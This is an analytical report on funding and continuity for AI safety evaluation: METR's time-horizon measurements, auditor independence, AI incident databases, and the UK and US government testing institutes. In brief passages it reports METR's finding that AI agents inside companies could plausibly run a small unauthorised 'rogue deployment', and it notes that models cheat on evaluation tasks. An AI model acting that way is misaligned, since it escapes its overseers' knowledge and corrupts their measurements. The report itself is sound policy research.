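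Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income. Losing one of these donors, unless it were among the largest, would do less damage than the loss of USAID did to the Demographic and Health Surveys.

METR's budget is less clear. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile with an AI-written summary, gives an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million for 2025. If the budget figure is roughly right, the Audacious gift could have paid for about two years of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that its three main areas of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, for a total of $15 million.

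METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it has tightened its rules on donations from their employees. In an earlier online post, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said it was open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and employee gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

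The companies do give METR free use of their models, which METR describes as "significant". This access probably matters more than the money it saves, because if a developer such as OpenAI refuses access to an unreleased model, METR cannot get it by finding another donor.

METR's main difficulty in 2025 was hiring. Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that rapidly rising pay at those companies made fundraising more urgent. Health ministries that ran DHIS2 had a similar problem.

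By mid-2026, METR had used its money to hire some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It had also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, for others to use.

Larger and steadier funding also made it possible to assess whole companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the assessment will need to be repeated soon to stay current.

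Large gifts vary in how freely staff can spend them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which is probably the first annual instalment of the $68 million, three-year award described earlier, since it is a third of the total. Epoch AI can spend general support on any of its work, whereas a $2.7 million grant from the same funder in March was for its public tracker of data centres.

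### What it costs to keep measuring

METR's best-known monitoring project is its time-horizon series, which it has updated since March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. The curve has this form:

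P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what each new measurement involves. Staff connect the model to suitable tools and practise on a small set of tasks. They then run it six times on each of the main tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but it usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR has skipped some important models for lack of capacity.

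The tasks need maintenance as well. In January 2026, METR replaced its original collection:

| | Original collection | January 2026 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR had timed people doing | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the team added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old instructions were confusing, and some tasks had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The revised task set raised the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR published both sets of results so readers could see that the measuring tool had changed.

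METR could not remeasure every model. Companies had withdrawn some of them, which more money would not have changed, and others needed major changes to the testing software. For its longest trend line, METR therefore had to combine old results for early models with new results for later ones.

The new collection did not last long. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the latest addition to the series, and METR's revised estimate of its horizon was 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the useful life of a set of tasks is roughly:

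months = 3.6 × log₂(longest reliable horizon ÷ current horizon)

At this pace, the current horizon of 5.3 hours would reach the 16-hour limit in 5.7 months. The actual warning came a little less than five months after METR added Opus 4.5. If that pace continued, horizons would grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold during a two-year grant.

METR therefore had to build longer tasks again, and the best models reached 27 hours on the new ones. A tenfold increase would take them to 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Timing three professionals on one task of that length would take 810 hours and, at an assumed $100 an hour, cost $81,000. The WMDP grant would pay for timing only two such tasks.

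METR can avoid much of this expense by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, as it had already done for 26 of the 31 long tasks in the January collection. But these estimates add uncertainty to a measure that was already imprecise, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5.

AI might eventually make evaluation cheaper, but it has not yet replaced the people who design the tests. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were better at coding, so they may already be able to help build tests that people have designed.

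All this makes a time-horizon series a poor fit for a project grant. A two-year grant could pay for an excellent set of tasks that becomes too easy in the first year. A large, flexible gift lets an organisation change its plans without applying again, though it only postpones the need to raise more money.

### The auditor deadline

The newest possible source of income is the White House accord on AI, which companies signed in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to a timetable. By 31 December, each was to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

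These pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes their job as "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from continuous access to a brief annual review.

An outside evaluator does not necessarily charge a fee, although the statement also uses the word "hire". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". By then, Anthropic had brought in METR and was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment team.

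Anthropic does not pay METR for this inspection, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. So METR's donors are paying to inspect a company that was seeking a stock market valuation of more than $2 trillion. This arrangement protects METR from one conflict of interest, but it is hard to see why charities should cover the cost permanently.

### Whether fees would bring steady income

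The argument for required audits is that they would make evaluation a normal business expense. American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, so accounting firms can train staff and improve their methods without waiting for a donor. Compulsory reporting has similarly helped DHIS2 last. If each of the six companies paid $2.5 million a year, the total would match the $15 million that METR's three main areas could have used in 2026.

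A voluntary promise to hire an auditor once is much weaker than a recurring requirement, because the company could end the contract after a year or choose a cheaper firm. Steady demand would probably require a law that says how often audits must happen and what they must cover, or customers and insurers who insist on audits.

Even steady fees might not support shared tools. A company that pays for an audit wants an assessment of its own models and has little reason to fund a public series that measures its competitors. An auditor could add this cost to its fees, but a rival auditor could then use the free tools without contributing and charge less. Inspect Evals and DHIS2 also have users who don't contribute. A law could address the problem by requiring a small levy on each audit to fund public tests.

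### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. An auditor who wants the next contract knows this, so the company can influence it without making threats. Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

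An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

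*Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has since gained much better access, but it does not have the legal power of bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

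There are several ways to reduce these conflicts:

| Remedy | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No company money | Donors pay the evaluator, as they do at METR | Donations can end, and the company still controls access |
| Independence rules | The evaluator may not own shares in the company or depend on it financially | The company still chooses the evaluator |
| Pooled fees | Companies pay into a common fund, and another body assigns the auditors | That body must be independent and must last |
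| Public supervision | Officials with legal powers inspect the companies | It needs a law, a budget and expert staff |

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the non-audit services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a public body to inspect audit firms. It also gave independent board members the job of appointing auditors, though companies still pay their own auditors.

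An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for pooled fees. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

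The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the common fund. Its design would also be harder to copy in AI safety. A second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. Repeating a sample of the tests would still catch an auditor who invented results or left out bad ones.

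The AI Safety Fund originally had part of this structure, because the companies put in money and an outside body administered it. A pool for audits would need a more permanent manager than Meridian was, and a rule about who takes over if that manager closes. Otherwise, the companies' own association might again be the easiest replacement.

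## AI incident databases: volunteers, charities and an intergovernmental body

Tests and audits look for dangers before they cause harm, while an incident database records what has already gone wrong, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian or a lawyer filing court papers with invented citations. Aviation has long used such records to make flying safer. In late 2018 the AI researcher Sean McGregor, who later led the work on BenchRisk, began the AI Incident Database to help AI companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

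An engineer can learn from a single entry, but showing whether a kind of harm is becoming more common takes years of entries collected under the same rules. Interruptions therefore leave gaps that are hard to fill. A laboratory that skips a benchmark for a year can usually run it later, as long as the model is still available. But if a database stops collecting news reports for a year, a later search of the archives will be less complete, because some articles will have gone and obscure cases are easy to miss.

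Changes in the rules for recording incidents also damage a data series. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) noted that experts still had no agreed definition of an AI incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed a common format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should adopt it early, because aligning their systems afterwards would be "costly and inefficient".

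### How the AI Incident Database works

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database. An editor decides whether it describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and whether the incident is already in the database. Many of these decisions are difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Dutch families whom the authorities falsely accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database treats this as one incident, but an editor could have counted each family separately. Written guidelines help, but keeping the records consistent also requires editors who remember how they settled earlier cases.

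Other groups then classify the incidents by type of harm or cause of failure, but they have fallen behind. In 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, and the two main classification schemes covered only 214 and 188 of them. The MIT *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the reports instead. The project gets its reports from the database, so it would have no new ones to classify if the editors stopped.

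*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submitted reports. The contributors included 123 named people, but the AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, roughly 60% of each total. Atherton also teaches at Georgetown University, and the only other listed incident editor, McGregor, also runs the organisation. If Atherton left, the database would lose most of its output and much of its editorial knowledge.

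### Hosts, money and backlogs

The database opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. McGregor and others then founded a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to run it. After its funding increased fivefold, the new nonprofit advertised for its founding staff (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 to maintain the database, a rare example of a grant for upkeep, and the Mozilla Foundation gave it an award from its technology fund. Since 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, has provided substantial support, including engineers.

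The database survived these changes but has had backlogs. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) found that many links submitted without a full report had waited one to two years for review. The database's website still lists two large collections, from Georgetown and the University of California, Irvine, as waiting to be entered.

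Its regular roundups of new incidents also paused between July 2023 and February 2024. They later went from monthly to every two months and then quarterly. This suggests the staff had less time to write, though they may have kept adding incidents throughout.

The number of new entries has grown recently. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 for August to October 2025. Atherton then reported 108 for the next quarter, 109 in the spring roundup, and 148 for May to July in the August 2026 roundup.

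Many of these entries describe old events. Among the first 122 entries in the latest batch, about two-thirds of those with a date describe events from before May 2026, and about 40% describe events from before 2026. Editors can therefore fill some gaps later, but the count for 2025 was still rising in mid-2026, so anyone who compared it with 2024 too early would have used too low a figure for 2025.

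The AI Incident Database is still short of money, and in December 2025 its traffic exceeded its free hosting limit. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote that philanthropy is poorly suited to maintenance and announced a one-year trial of sponsorship by companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. The trial is no longer than many project grants. Sponsors get early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Because they sell protection against AI failures, they may benefit when failures look common, which is a different conflict of interest from that of AI developers.

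### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) depends far less on people. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process it has used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on those related to AI.
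2. A small language model discards irrelevant events. A larger one labels the others as incidents, where AI has led to harm, or hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models repeat this for each article, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The system compares the event with the ten most similar entries and merges any that match.

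The published method does not require a person to approve each entry, and the OECD does not check the articles' accuracy. The system collects articles about an event for only four days, so coverage of a lawsuit filed months later will probably create a second entry for the same harm.

The OECD's AIM, which is still labelled "Beta", grew from 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, or about 29 a day. The AI Incident Database added 466 entries in the year to July 2026, or 1.3 a day.

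Much of that difference comes from what AIM counts. AIM classed five of its eight entries dated 5 December as hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's MI6 and a cryptocurrency company's new security fund. Two entries from 4 December described the same fall in Bitcoin's price. AIM also labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff had stopped it before the victim lost any money.

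AIM has a lasting host in the OECD, which gets most of its money from member governments. AIM has also had support from a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's methodology gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is unclear whether AIM has the permanent staff and budget line that institutional ownership requires.

The main break in AIM's continuity came in November 2024, when a new method replaced its older machine-learning techniques. A jump in that month might reflect only the new software, so the OECD later began relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. The same problem will arise whenever OpenAI withdraws a model that AIM uses. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would show how much of any jump came from the switch. METR did something similar when it published results from both of its task collections.

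### More entries or more harm

A rise in recorded incidents can have several causes. The number of records is roughly:

N = E × h × r

Here E is exposure (how much people use a kind of AI system), h is the number of harmful incidents per use, and r is the share of those incidents that reach the database. If use doubles while h and r stay the same, the count doubles even though each use is as safe as before. If editors or journalists become more attentive, r rises and the count goes up without any new harm.

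The entries from Kosovo show that r can have a large effect. Reports of AI-made videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards, which produced a cluster of entries. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. AIM had eight matching entries from the United States for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the apparent increase came from repeated entries.

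They then estimated the underlying numbers from percentages that OpenAI had published, estimates of how many Americans used ChatGPT, and the main chatbots' shares of web traffic. Conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm increased, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and under the researchers' own model, the probability of this pattern of growing use and falling risk was only 59%. Even so, counting entries in either database could not have revealed the pattern.

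### How losing an editor would distort the count

Suppose, for illustration, that the press reports 500 qualifying incidents in the first year and that the number grows by 20% a year. Two editors can process 600 a year between them. One leaves before the second year, and a new grant pays for three editors in the third. They start with the backlog.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
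| Qualifying incidents | 500 | 600 | 720 |
| Editing capacity | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Count by date of entry | 500 | 300 | 900 |
| Count by date of incident, at the end of year 3 | 500 | 600 | 600 |

Incidents seem to fall by 40% and then triple when counted by date of entry. When counted by date of incident, they seem to stop growing in the third year, because 120 cases have not yet been entered. Neither series shows the steady 20% growth. If a fifth of the 300 backlogged cases had become impossible to verify, the second year's count would stay at 540 permanently.

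The mix of incidents could also change, because an editor with too little time would probably enter deaths before minor errors. This would make AI failures look more severe than they are. Publishing the size of the queue and the hours spent editing each quarter would take little effort and help researchers correct for this.

### A charity or an intergovernmental body

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
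|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Uncertain income and heavy reliance on one editor, but anyone can download a full copy | A lasting host, but reliance on an outside news service and AI models, and no bulk download |
| Independence | No government control, but sponsors have a say in development | Governments help set definitions, but software selects the entries |
| Detail | Editors link old and new reports and can handle unusual cases | Standard labels for every entry, with more duplicates and doubtful classifications |
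| Speed | Days to years | Usually one to four days |

The OECD is more likely than the charity to exist in 20 years, but the charity currently produces the more careful record. Automation may also protect the OECD's independence, since no official has to decide whether to list an incident that embarrasses a member government. Governments could still change the definitions to limit what AIM covers, or end the project.

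The charity's editors could check a random 100 AIM entries each quarter, though they could not check all 29 added each day. That sample would be enough to estimate the share of duplicates or wrong labels to within about ten percentage points, and to notice if a new model made AIM much less accurate. Paying the editors for this would also give them a regular income.

### Legal duties to report incidents

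Both databases miss harm that never reaches the news. Companies know about much of this harm but have good reason not to report it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that people who sue a company can often obtain its internal records, so an honest account of a failure may help them win. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared network of databases, but after eight years this has mostly not happened.

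Laws can require reports instead. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the duties specific to AI as of May 2026:

- **European Union:** The AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office.
- **California:** The law known as SB 53 covers a few leading developers and only the gravest events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model.
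- **New York:** The RAISE Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027.

They found no such duties elsewhere. These laws could supply reports as long as they remain in force, regardless of grants or press interest. But none requires officials to publish the individual reports, so the public databases may gain little. Authorities will also need staff to compare the reports and keep the categories stable, or they will build up backlogs of their own.

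In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026 (H.R. 9333) would define the main terms and create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over what companies must report, and suggests that governments start with security incidents, which they already have experience collecting.

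## Government institutes, joint tests and African evaluation projects

Under new incident-reporting laws, governments will learn of AI failures after they happen. Britain and the United States also have public institutes that test models before release. The British institute is much more secure than the American one, although both have a mandate, a budget line and their own staff, which should make them the most secure owners that evaluation infrastructure could have. Most countries have nothing comparable.

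### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, a Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" and told the institute to focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. The institute has survived a change of governing party, though with a narrower mission.

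Because AISI is part of a ministry, ministers could reorganise or close it without passing a law. It also can't compel a company to hand over a model. Founders Pledge points out that both AISI and its American counterpart test models on a voluntary basis.

The government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, on top of the £60 million a year already planned through 2029/30, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spent the extra money evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget would rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

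### Whether political support for AISI has weakened

In mid-2026, Founders Pledge wrote that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions had weakened and that "what took years to build could be dismantled quickly". It gave $100,000 to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for opinion polls and press work to defend those institutions. Because it is funding this campaign, Founders Pledge has a reason to stress the danger, and its article cites no cut or ministerial statement.

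AISI's budget provided some evidence for the claim. The planned £60 million a year was 9% less than AISI received in 2025/26, and it would stay flat while prices rose. AISI had also reduced its contract for the Inspect Evals library, which the contractor blamed partly on budget constraints. In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. This question concerns the institute's powers more than its popularity, since an institute that relies on companies' goodwill may not suit a country that wants to regulate them.

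Evidence from the following weeks suggests the opposite. Besides the £120 million, AISI received unusually public backing from the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AISI was a "global asset", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham, who is Labour, credited Sunak with founding it.

He also read out part of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham called for independent experts to check how AI companies manage risks, possibly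 from inside the companies. If that became law, AISI might no longer depend on voluntary access.

Founders Pledge's warning may have been reasonable when it appeared, but it is out of date at the end of 2026. Still, the change took a few months and could reverse as quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the extra money followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Support prompted by alarm may fade if the next few years are quieter.

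### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with more emphasis on national security and helping American industry. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

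ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Yet the centre's job has grown. In June 2026, Trump ordered the government to test the cyber abilities of leading models before release, with up to 30 days of early access from developers.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in June 2026 there was still no law establishing it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and rename it again. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate vote.

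The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The centre's leadership has been even less stable than its name. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, though an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the head of the parent institute was still running the centre.

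It is also unclear whom the centre answers to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House connection was informal. Critics fear political staff could soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

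Either could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because the centre has stopped publishing its test reports. In August, Congress began asking why. The tests may still help officials, but other researchers can't learn from or check them.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of a ministry | Part of a standards agency, with a bill to put it into law |
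| Yearly budget | £60 million planned, plus a share of the new £120 million | $10 million |
| Length of funding | Plans to March 2030, which the government treats as a guide | One year at a time |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | One acting director with another full-time job |
| Names since 2023 | Two | Three |

### Authority over design and over infrastructure

Evaluators without a large public budget have to borrow what they need. A November 2026 study led from the University of Oxford examines what they give up in return. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of authority:

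- **Design authority** is control over what a test measures and how. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, and contributing tasks or translations under rules that someone else has set.
- **Infrastructure authority** is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs, and over the terms on which others can use them.

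A team in Nairobi could write realistic tasks about mobile-phone fraud while an institute in another country runs them and decides which answers count as failures. The team would have some design authority but no infrastructure authority, and more money for writing tasks would not change that.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four types of arrangement:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure |
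|---|---|---|
| **Others control the design** | Extractive collaboration: the evaluator supplies data or labour | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests |
| **The evaluator controls the design** | Dependent innovation: it can't run or repeat its test without help | Constrained independence: it can do both, within its means |

The researchers then rated evaluators' independence as none, minimal, partial or high. They defined independence as the freedom to choose methods and publish findings, and the ability to run tests, repeat them and keep testing over time. Three researchers classified each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

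### Who ran the models in three joint tests

One of the study's two datasets covers an international network of ten government institutes, including AISI and the American centre. The network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Test | What it covered | Who led it | What Kenya did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One Meta model on three benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore | Not recorded |
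| February 2025 | Two models in ten languages, plus a cybersecurity part | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Annotated answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cyberattacks) | Wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and again annotated Kiswahili answers |

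The institutes that led a test also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in every exercise. Australia never led, but ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Only Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

Kenya's role had clearly grown by the third test, when it designed tasks as well as annotating answers. France was the only other institute outside the lead group to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and applied its own scoring rules. Of the four institutes outside the lead group that helped design the third test, only Kenya did not also run models. Nothing in the records gives Kenya a right to run its tasks again.

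This does not show that anyone shut Kenya out. Canada is rich and had a similar role, and either country may have agreed to specialise, since ten institutes would waste money if they all ran the same tests. The evidence is also limited. Seven of the study's 29 records are blank because the report on the first test named only its three leaders, and Adan and colleagues warn that such reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's.

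The study suggests that not controlling the scoring tools might affect accuracy. In the third test, AI models scored the answers and people checked the scores. The models and the people disagreed 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya didn't control the scoring tools, and India wasn't a member of the network.

The second test weakens this argument, because its automated scorer disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), even though Japan was one of the leaders and ran its own tests. Local control would probably help people notice such errors, but it wouldn't prevent them.

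### Twelve African projects

For the other dataset, Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Two of these are Kenya's parts in the second and third joint tests, so the datasets overlap.

| Design | Infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
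|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | Kenya in the February 2025 test | None |
| External | External | An American audit of medical AI; a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound | Not assessed |
| Partly African | External | Kenya in the July 2025 test | Minimal |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African | InkubaLM, a small language model and its tests | Partial |
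| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets | High |
| African-led | None used | A Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | Only over their own analysis |

IrokoBench had the most scattered support. Its team, led by the African research community Masakhane, had people translate three sets of questions into 17 languages. The project relied on the Lacuna Fund, computing credits from Oracle, an OpenAI access programme, a Google academic programme and a grant from Cohere For AI. Each covered a different need for a short time, so having five supporters was not necessarily safer than having one. The team had to apply five times and would have to apply again to test new models.

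None of the company programmes in the study offers long-term access that renews automatically. Amazon's research credits, for example, last 12 months at a time. A company can also end access to its models, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending it.

Governments also accept such help. Britain is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The government has far more bargaining power than Masakhane, but the laboratory will also depend partly on what the two companies choose to provide.

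Trained people, time, and a leading role in the research were scarcer than computing power in two projects. The Spanish team ran its ultrasound study on one consumer-grade graphics card. African hospitals supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten of the paper's authors came from African institutions, but their credited role was collecting images. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, which would cost $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. A foundation grant covered it.

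### The argument against project funding

Adan and colleagues argue from these cases that project funding suits single evaluations but not lasting evaluation capacity. Companies update their models constantly, so an evaluator has to repeat its tests, keep experienced staff and build up knowledge of how people in a particular country use AI. A project grant can pay for one excellent test, but when the grant ends, the staff leave and their access expires, so the next project has to hire people and arrange access again. They therefore recommend multi-year funding for institutions, dedicated computing power and local control over priorities.

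The argument makes sense, and METR's experience supports it, since METR's tasks became too easy within months and needed replacing. But the study adds less evidence than it first seems to.

The study reports that all 12 projects ran on time-limited resources, but its case notes clearly support this for only seven. Among the other five, SAfriSenti had no specific funding and used a university's own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, while the Kenyan critique and Rwandan review needed only published documents. A safer conclusion is that no project documented standing capacity, meaning dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years.

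That also means the study has no comparison group of projects with standing capacity, so it can't show that such projects do better. The sample is also small and includes only projects that left good public records. Most of them measured language skills or medical performance, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing for dangerous abilities.

The link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they define independence partly as being able to run and repeat tests. They argue that the cases still add something, since design authority alone never raised independence above "partial". But their scale defines "partial" as controlling the design while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project with design authority alone could not have scored higher.

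They also classify company credits inconsistently. Their rule counts credits as partial control of infrastructure, and they apply it to InkubaLM. But they class Uhura and AfroBench, which also used credits, and IrokoBench, which used both grants and credits, as having no control. They may have a good reason, perhaps because InkubaLM's makers owned the model they tested. If they applied the rule to all four projects, the "dependent innovation" group would contain only the two projects that ran no models.

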